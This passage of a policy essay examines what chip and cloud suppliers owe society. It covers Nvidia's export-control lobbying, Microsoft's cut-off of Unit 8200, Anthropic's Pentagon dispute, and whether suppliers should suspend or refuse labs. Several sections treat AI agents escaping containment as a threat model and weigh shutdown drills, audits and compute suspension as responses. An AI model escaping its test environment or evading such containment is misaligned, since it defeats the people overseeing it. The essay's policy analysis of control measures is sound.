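Nvidia also has an interest in the answer, because it has begun to sell containment. SMARTmania describes a product Nvidia launched in September that sets limits on AI agents and, by Nvidia's account, can isolate an agent within milliseconds if it breaks them. Nvidia therefore employs people who understand the problem, but it could be tempted to judge a lab safer because the lab bought its product.

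In September Huang said that AI needed no new laws and that companies should pause only if a product becomes unsafe, according to Dina. Huang says he doesn't want the job of judging the labs, but if Congress takes his advice, it will leave that job to the labs themselves and their suppliers.

Nvidia has a more developed process for preventing smuggling. Companies that failed to get onto its list of approved buyers in Asia can make changes and reapply, according to SMARTmania's summary of a *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources. A similar process for unsafe AI would need a published standard, a named decision-maker, and a way for the lab to appeal. Without these, Huang's statement commits Nvidia to very little. If his resignation in November had lasted, the statement might not have bound his successor.

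### From terms of use to refusal

A supplier can do many things short of refusing to sell. The mildest is to set terms of use, like the lists of forbidden activities that cloud customers already accept. These terms give the supplier grounds to act, but only after it finds out that a customer has broken them.

Safety conditions in a supply contract go further by requiring the customer to do something. A lab might have to let outside testers examine its containment, take part in shutdown drills, and report any escape to the supplier within 72 hours. If it didn't comply, the supplier could suspend service without breaking the contract. Banks similarly lend money for a ship on condition that the owner keeps it insured and in good repair.

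Staged delivery gives the supplier something to withhold. Suppose a lab orders 100,000 chips in four batches of 25,000, and an outside reviewer must confirm before each batch that the lab's agents can't escape from their test environment. The lab fails the test before the third batch. It can keep serving its customers with the 50,000 chips it has, but it has to fix the fault to get the rest. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, each missing batch is worth about $55 million a month to the lab, so putting off a $20 million repair for a month would cost more than the repair itself.

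Suppliers already tie some deals to commercial milestones, as AMD does with its warrant for OpenAI, and a contract could include safety milestones too.

After an incident, a cloud firm could suspend one training run while leaving the lab's finished products online, so that a hospital using them wouldn't lose service. A chip seller can't switch off chips it has already delivered, but it can hold back the next shipment and withdraw its engineers.

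Refusal means deciding not to supply the lab at all. In a joint refusal, several suppliers agree not to supply it, which makes it much harder for the lab to find another supplier and creates legal problems.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft partially suspended service to an Israeli military unit. On 6 August, *The Guardian* and two other outlets reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store and process huge numbers of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He wrote that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" but a company that decides what to offer its customers.

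Microsoft did this by examining its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, without reading the unit's data, according to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*. A cloud firm can therefore use its own records to enforce some of its terms, though in this case journalists had to tell Microsoft where to look.

The unit probably moved the calls before Microsoft acted. They appear to have left a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands within days of the first report, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to *Guardian* reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon didn't comment. The digital-rights group EFF called Microsoft's decision a positive step and said that neither Google nor Amazon had substantively answered its questions about their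 human-rights promises. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups wanted Microsoft to go further and suspend all business contributing to serious abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

The unit lost some storage and AI services but apparently kept its archive. Microsoft did at least cut off the unit directly, whereas Polaroid had relied on a distributor that went on selling.

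A lab could easily copy a finished model to another cloud, but a training run is much harder to move. A lab that loses 100,000 chips halfway through a run has to find another 100,000 that nobody is using, and while chips are scarce that may take months. Suspending a lab's access to compute is therefore more effective against a model in training than against a finished one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

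Anthropic sells AI models rather than compute, but its dispute with the Pentagon is the fullest recent example of what can happen to a technology company that sets terms for a powerful customer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

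Amodei (2026) gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He thought the law on surveillance hadn't caught up with AI, and that AI wasn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider if it preferred one.

The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these restrictions and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon was using Claude. The Pentagon still wanted them removed. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

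After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon's formal letter in March was narrower. It covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon and did not affect the vast majority of Anthropic's customers, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

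Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws. In August, one of them, a California court, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against Anthropic on the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority didn't require hostile intent. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority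 Under FASCSA* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

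Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). So the penalty was severe, but a company growing that quickly could survive it.

The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to cloud firms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether a cloud provider would now count as a supply chain risk for saying it will shut off a service if the government doesn't pay. If a cloud firm kept the right to suspend a lab's machines after an escape, and the Pentagon used that lab's models on the same machines, the Pentagon might treat that right as a risk too. A careful cloud firm would probably keep government work on separate machines, so that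 it could stop a dangerous training run without interrupting that work.

### The argument for refusing

A supplier might have a duty to refuse a lab for the following reasons:

1. There is a serious risk that the lab will do grave harm with the compute.
2. The supplier knows this, or would know it if it had asked the questions it should have asked.
3. By refusing, the supplier can prevent the harm or make it much less likely.
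4. It can do so at an acceptable cost, and nothing milder would work.
5. Anyone in that position ought to refuse.

This resembles the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people must prevent very bad things when they can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance. Singer applied it to strangers who could give money to famine relief. A supplier is in a worse position than those strangers because it would be helping to cause the harm, and most people think contributing to a harm is worse than failing to prevent one. Someone who takes this view may not need the third premise. For example, a shopkeeper who knows that a man wants a gun to kill his wife shouldn't sell him one, even if the shop next door will.

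When the buyer is an adversary, the premises are often easy to establish. If a buyer has lied about where the chips are going, the supplier has specific evidence against that buyer and can usually sell the chips to an honest customer instead.

For a lawful lab, the first two premises are harder to establish. The labs' warnings oblige a supplier to ask questions, but they don't show that any particular lab is about to cause a disaster. A supplier would know much more if a lab's agents had escaped twice through the same fault and the lab refused to say whether it had fixed the fault.

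A supplier's power to prevent harm depends on timing. Losing half its chips might delay a fast-growing lab by about five months, based on the earlier estimate. That could give the lab enough time to repair its containment, though it wouldn't keep dangerous AI from ever existing.

The longer a supplier withholds compute, the more likely the danger must be to justify the cost. Suppose a cloud firm gets an alarm that a model is escaping from a cluster of 100,000 chips, each renting for $3 an hour. Stopping the cluster for a week costs about $50 million in lost computing. If a real escape would do $5 billion of damage, the pause is worth it when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 1%. Stopping the cluster for a year would cost $2.6 billion and would be worth it only if that chance were above 53%.

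These calculations assume that a week is long enough to find the fault and that the damage has a limit. If the escape could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe, even a year's suspension would be worth it at odds of about 1 in 3,800. A supplier that takes catastrophe seriously could therefore justify drastic action on thin evidence, which is a reason to care about who makes the estimate.

If a suspension and a repair would remove most of the danger, the fourth premise fails and the supplier shouldn't refuse the lab outright. For lawful labs, the argument therefore usually supports conditions and pauses. It supports refusal only when a lab won't accept them or keeps breaking them.

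### Contracts, rivals and the labs' own chips

Some suppliers have promised to supply a lab for years. Oracle, for example, would face an enormous claim for damages if it stopped serving OpenAI, unless its contract allowed it to. But a promise isn't always a good reason to hand something over. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that someone who has borrowed weapons from a friend shouldn't return them if the friend has since gone mad. A supplier that breaks its promise because it thinks a lab has become dangerous may still owe compensation, and it should certainly pay if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

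Existing contracts are a much weaker excuse for leaving safety conditions out of new deals. A supplier can write these conditions into each new contract and ask for them whenever an old one comes up for renewal or expansion. If it keeps signing contracts without them, it can't claim for long that its contracts prevent it from acting.

Rivals may also step in. Within hours of the action against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, as Barry recounts. OpenAI accepted "any lawful purpose" but added limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons like the ones Anthropic had insisted on. Sam Altman called the original version "sloppy and opportunistic", and OpenAI revised it within days. Critics think the agreement's protections are weaker than they look. Still, the Pentagon's replacement supplier set some conditions, perhaps partly because of Anthropic's refusal and the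 protests that followed. A refusal can therefore improve the terms even if it doesn't stop the sale.

A lab that fears being cut off could design its own chips, as Google does. This option limits what Nvidia can demand over five or ten years, but it does little for a lab that needs chips next month. The lab would also still need TSMC to manufacture the chips, so it would exchange one powerful supplier for another.

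A cheaper way for a developer to avoid a supplier's conditions is to use several suppliers at once, as Anthropic does. If Amazon imposed strict conditions and Google didn't, Anthropic could run its riskiest work on Google's machines. Conditions therefore work best when all the major suppliers impose similar ones.

Suppliers may also object that they don't know enough to judge whether a lab is safe. For that reason, a contract is better based on facts a cloud firm can check, such as whether the lab reported an escape on time, than on a vague word like "unsafe". It can name an independent reviewer to judge the rest.

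### Why suppliers can't simply act together

American law generally lets a company acting alone choose its customers. The Supreme Court said so in 1919, in a case about the soap maker Colgate, but made an exception for a company trying to create or keep a monopoly. Nvidia has to be careful because it dominates its market. If it cited safety as its reason for cutting off a lab that was designing its own chips, a court might not believe it.

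An agreement between competitors is much riskier. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers and manufacturers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, saying they were protecting themselves against piracy. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1941, holding that they couldn't organise a boycott to stop the copying even if it was wrong.

Safety isn't a reliable defence either. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument and said it should be made to Congress. Jointly refusing to supply a careless lab is different from banning price competition, and not every joint refusal is automatically illegal. But no sensible lawyer would advise Nvidia, AMD and Google to agree on a list of labs they will refuse to supply.

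Suppliers have safer ways to cooperate. An independent body could publish a containment test, and each supplier could decide for itself whether to require it. Suppliers can ask the Justice Department how it would view a plan before they carry it out. They can also jointly ask Congress for a rule, since antitrust law generally allows companies to petition the government.

### Private conditions and public rules

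Even a legal and well-informed refusal to sell gives private executives power over who may build AI. The Pentagon's supporters made a similar complaint about Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

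His worry is reasonable, particularly if a vendor can change its mind during a war, but it is a better argument for agreeing terms in advance than for having none. Anthropic's terms were written down, and it offered an orderly handover. A cloud firm that added a condition halfway through a lab's training run would be much harder to defend.

The government can also abuse its power. In a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argued that the appeals court's ruling would let this and future administrations punish any company that falls out of favour. They also said no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might get it blacklisted. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) similarly notes that officials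 might use the law against American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's stated needs.

A public rule would resolve most of the objections. If a law required every large cloud firm to suspend a training run after a serious escape, a lab couldn't avoid the suspension by moving to another American cloud. The firms wouldn't need an agreement among themselves, so antitrust law would be much less of a problem. A supplier that suspended a run because the law required it would usually have a defence against a breach-of-contract claim. A regulator could hire the experts that suppliers lack, and a lab could challenge its decision in court. The cloud firms would be the enforcers that Heim and colleagues describe, and public officials would decide when to suspend a run.

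But Congress may never pass such a rule, or may pass a bad one, and a lab could move some of its work abroad. A regulator might also take weeks to act when an escape requires a response within minutes. Private conditions are therefore worth having until a rule passes, and for emergencies after that, as long as suppliers publish them and treat comparable labs alike.

The measures that survive these objections depend on which harm the supplier is trying to prevent.

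| Measure | Adversary seeking chips | Lawful AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Useful as grounds for cutting it off | Useful, but too weak alone |
| Safety conditions | Little use, because it will lie | Yes, in every new contract |
| Staged delivery with audits | Yes, checking where earlier chips went | Yes, with an independent auditor |
| Suspension | Yes, on credible signs of diversion | Yes, for the run concerned and for a limited time |
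| Refusal by one supplier | Yes | Only if it has done something specific and won't put it right |
| Joint refusal | Yes, through export controls | Only under a public rule |

Refusing an adversary is easier to justify partly because the state has often already decided the question. Anthropic went beyond what the law clearly required when it cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei says this cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. Barry thinks the company may also have calculated that its refusals would help its brand. A supplier can be right about a customer whatever its motives, but a refusal is better evidence that it believes its stated reasons if it loses money by refusing.

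A supplier that refuses to serve a lawful lab should be able to explain what the lab did wrong and what it would have to do to be supplied again. If the supplier can't, it probably doesn't know enough to refuse. It may still be right to suspend the lab's access to compute for a few days while someone investigates.

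## Lobbying against export controls and chip-security rules

Export controls often determine whether a supplier may sell to an adversary. Jensen Huang relied on this when he told the Senate in December 2026 that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But Nvidia has also spent two years trying to loosen them.

Suppose a factory is allowed to put 10 kilograms of a chemical into a river each day. Its owner persuades the government to raise the limit to 100, and then discharges 90. If people downstream fall ill, he can truthfully say that he obeyed the law, but he shares responsibility for the higher limit because he campaigned for it.

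How bad this looks depends on how he lobbied. If he argued openly and shared his data, the lobbying wasn't wrong, though he still has to defend the 90 kilograms on their merits. If he hid a study showing that the chemical was poisonous, he is largely to blame for the officials' mistake. If he bribed the minister, the new limit may not reflect anyone's judgment about the river.

Nvidia has done plenty of open arguing. Its critics say it has also misled officials and paid for influence.

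### From the Diffusion Rule to the H200

Nvidia used to leave most of its political work to trade associations. It spent $90,000 on lobbying in Washington in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023, according to figures from the research group OpenSecrets cited in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025).

On 13 January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would cap how many AI chips most countries, including Switzerland and Mexico, could import. The United States and 18 close allies would be exempt, while China and Russia would stay under the existing bans. Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule "sweeping overreach" and praised the first Trump administration. Huang later told a House committee that the rule would force American chipmakers to retreat from the rest of the world as they already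 had from China, according to *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025). The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

Nvidia also wanted to sell to China. In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within US export limits. In August, after meeting Huang, Trump agreed to allow the sales if the government got 15% of the revenue. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) objected that if the chip was a security risk, a payment didn't make it safer. It also warned that allies whom Washington had pressed to give up sales to China would find its security arguments harder to believe.

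The more powerful H200 followed in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This time the government's share was 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the chips take an indirect route that lets the government collect the money as a tariff, according to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*. The New Republic's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops Bombshell About His Ballroom Donation* reports that, according to Gregory Meeks, the House Democrat who questioned Huang in private, Huang told lawmakers that Trump had first asked for 50%.

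By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. The Pentagon now lists two of the buyers, Tencent (150,000 chips) and Alibaba (75,000), as Chinese military companies. If each chip sold for $25,000 and the government's 25% share applied to all of them, the government would earn $5.5 billion from sales it had approved.

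Very few of these chips reached China, mainly because Beijing restricted the purchases. Nvidia earned about $60 million from the licensed H20s, and H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of its data-center revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Its lobbying on these two chips has therefore probably done little harm so far, but Nvidia doesn't deserve credit for that, because it was trying to sell far more.

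### The bills before Congress

Congress is considering three main bills that would tighten the rules again.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are |
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more oversight of chip exports; the latest draft would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them |
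| Match Act | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China |

The Senate has put all three into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House has helped draft them but hasn't endorsed them. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). None had become law by then. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group for AI security, gives at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

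Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* notes that the measures could hurt Nvidia and AMD, as well as Microsoft and OpenAI, which want to build data centers abroad. It adds that the White House's alliance with Nvidia and other tech companies helped stall earlier attempts at chip restrictions.

### Tracking chips and switching them off

The Chip Security Act would allow three ways of checking where a chip is. Inspectors could visit the data center, the company could sign a statement, or the chip could send a signal when it connects to a network. A checker can use the signal's delay to calculate the chip's maximum distance, as Nvidia's own tracking software already does. The signal is the hardest method to evade, and a research center at Georgetown University found in September that it was also the cheapest, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo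 en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

The bill would let officials find a smuggled chip but not disable it. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors it, plans a stricter bill next year. Under that bill, operators would need a licence to run advanced chips. Each chip would have to check its licence before connecting, so whoever could cancel licences could in effect turn chips off remotely.

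In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building off switches into chips, writing that they would be a gift to hackers. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to listen in. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Foreign buyers might also refuse a chip that Washington could turn off. Days before Reber's post, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20. Nvidia denied that there were any.

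This is a good argument against Foster's next bill. A thief or a hostile government that took control of the licensing system might be able to shut down thousands of data centers at once, including ones that hospitals depend on. The argument is much weaker against location checks, since someone who hacked those would learn roughly where some chips were.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also objected that the bill's requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" when he discussed the technical details with them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

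Foster's account is easier to believe now that Nvidia plans to require neoclouds outside the United States to use its tracking software. Software that a cooperative customer runs is easier to build than a check that can resist a determined smuggler, so the association may have had the harder task in mind. But if Foster is right, Nvidia let its trade association raise a doubt that Nvidia's own staff didn't share, on a question Congress was trying to decide. Nvidia isn't responsible for everything the association writes, but it was in the best position to correct this claim.

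### The case for looser controls

Nvidia's policy case starts with the point that developers write software for the chips they have and find it hard to switch later. The company argues that if Chinese developers can't buy its chips, they will write for Huawei's. They would then give away models that run best on Huawei hardware, and people in poorer countries would buy that hardware to run them. Barry, one of Huang's critics, accepts that this would do real harm to America as well as to Nvidia.

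Export controls can also create the foreign competitors they are meant to hold back. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign companies responded by building satellites with no American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. A former congressman who voted for those rules cites this history in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) to argue against the three chip bills. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

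Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, defended Huang's position more broadly in November in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. He argues that AI is an information technology with mostly civilian uses, not a weapon, and that it has no finish line and so isn't a race. He thinks the United States came to lead the digital economy through open markets, and can't control computing without extending the controls to more and more of that economy. He compares chip controls to America's attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of encryption, which the government gave up after businesses and campaigners revolted.

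These precedents are less worrying for chips than they look. Anyone could copy encryption software, and Europe already had companies that could build satellites, but China still can't make enough advanced chips, partly because it can't buy the best machines for making them. Mueller also cites the $47 billion chip fund that Beijing launched in May 2024. China set up the first fund in that series in 2014, eight years before the main American controls on AI chips, so the controls may have sped up China's effort but didn't start it. A lead of several months can also allow time to repair vulnerable software, even if AI development has no end point.

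Still, an informed person could oppose some of these controls in good faith. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis and calls himself a hawk on China, wants the MATCH Act to pass. But in *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*, by Schneider, Patel and Nanos, he calls a separate bill on renting chips to Chinese companies "pretty dumb". One argument for allowing the rentals is that American companies keep the profit and can cut the customer off, which they can't do after selling a chip.

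Companies that want stricter controls have commercial interests too. When Anthropic argued for the Diffusion Rule in 2025, Nvidia accused it of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security was bigger than any one company's interest. But Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, and while chips are scarce, those that don't go to China are available to American labs, including Anthropic. These interests are a reason to check Anthropic's claims as carefully as Nvidia's, but they don't justify ignoring either company.

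### What an executive owes the government

Barry argues that executives who build strategically important technology have a civic duty to tell the government what that technology can do, including in the wrong hands, even when this costs them sales. His model is J. Fred Bucy, the president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments. In 1976 Bucy chaired a Pentagon task force that advised the government to control militarily critical technologies rather than finished products. Congress adopted much of the task force's report in a 1979 export law. Barry thinks this worked because a senior executive voluntarily spoke on the record.

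Bucy's advice may have suited his company, Texas Instruments, which sold finished products and would presumably have been happy for the controls to focus on something else. The duty Barry describes can therefore require an executive to be honest, but not to be disinterested.

Huang and Amodei could both quote Bucy in their own defence. Huang could argue that if the important thing is the ability to make chips, America should guard the chipmaking machines and sell the chips, which are finished products. Amodei could quote Bucy because chips are finished products only from Nvidia's point of view, and labs use them as machines for making models.

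Barry also comes close to treating disagreement as a lack of candour. He faults Huang for rejecting Dwarkesh Patel's premise that a chip seller has some responsibility if China uses the chips to train a dangerous hacking model. If Huang thinks the premise is wrong, he would be dishonest to pretend otherwise. He doesn't owe the government a particular opinion, but Nvidia should tell officials the facts they can't easily find out for themselves: what a restricted chip can do, whether it can report its location, and how many chips the company has lost track of.

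By that narrower standard, Barry still has a good complaint. Nvidia was one of the first partners in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up to fix important software before other labs could match Mythos. So Nvidia took the danger seriously enough to join, but Huang didn't mention this to Patel and called his argument a "loser premise".

Some of Huang's figures also need checking. He told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips in a record year. The former congressman, who sides with Huang, gives a figure of just over 300,000 AI processors in China for the first half of 2025. The two may be counting different things, but anyone deciding whether China already has enough chips needs to know which number to use.

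Nvidia said in October 2026 that the chip diversion that authorities and journalists had found was a "drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has. Fernholz cites an Epoch AI estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. Nvidia was referring to known cases, so its statement could be accurate and still give Congress a very misleading picture.

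Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors, as quoted in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. When she challenged his past statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion to China, he replied, "It was not a lie," and said he believed that Megaspeed hadn't diverted chips. He may sincerely believe this, but he addressed only one customer when she had asked about all of them.

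Warren also asked whether Nvidia had understated the military risk in its applications for export licences. Huang said Nvidia had argued that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. An army can make good use of a chip without depending on it, so this argument doesn't address the main question for officials, which is whether the Chinese military would benefit from the chips. If Nvidia made the same argument in its applications, the resulting licences are poor evidence that the sales were safe.

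A purely voluntary duty of candour would be fragile, because an executive who speaks up may lose sales to one who keeps quiet. Barry wants a new task force where chip and AI executives would give defence and intelligence officials their judgments on the record. The task force would help, provided the executives could discuss weaknesses in private when publishing them would assist smugglers.

Such a task force should also ask about the labs. Huang has said that AI needs no new laws and that most labs spend too little on checking their models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, is reworking a bill that would expand reporting of safety incidents and require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Nvidia's engineers may know a lot about how the labs work in practice. Their contracts probably stop them from volunteering a customer's secrets, but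 Nvidia could tell Congress in general terms what they have seen.

### The ballroom

Huang confirmed to senators under oath that Nvidia had given $25 million towards the ballroom Trump is building at the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. The Korea Times describes the money as Huang's own gift, but IBTimes UK reports that documents show a pledge by Nvidia. Huang also said he had attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate.

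The documents date Nvidia's ballroom pledge to October 2025, after the H20 licences and about two months before Trump announced the H200 decision. Nobody has publicly produced evidence that the pledge was made in exchange for either, and Nvidia says the gift had nothing to do with its business. The White House had asked for the money, and according to The Standard's *Nvidia's Huang said Trump solicited donation for ballroom*, Meeks says Huang testified that Trump asked personally.

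The request makes Nvidia look better in one way, because a company waiting for a decision worth billions may be afraid to refuse, but it makes the decision look worse. If a police officer asks a shopkeeper for a donation while considering his licence, the shopkeeper may be more victim than briber, but nobody should treat the licence as proof that his shop is safe.

Nvidia asked to remain anonymous. It could have given the money openly, or said that it would consider the request once the government had decided on its chips. Meeks also says Huang admitted to regularly deleting his messages, including those with Trump, and promised to keep them in future. The deleted messages might have helped Nvidia show that the gift and the licence were unrelated, if they were.
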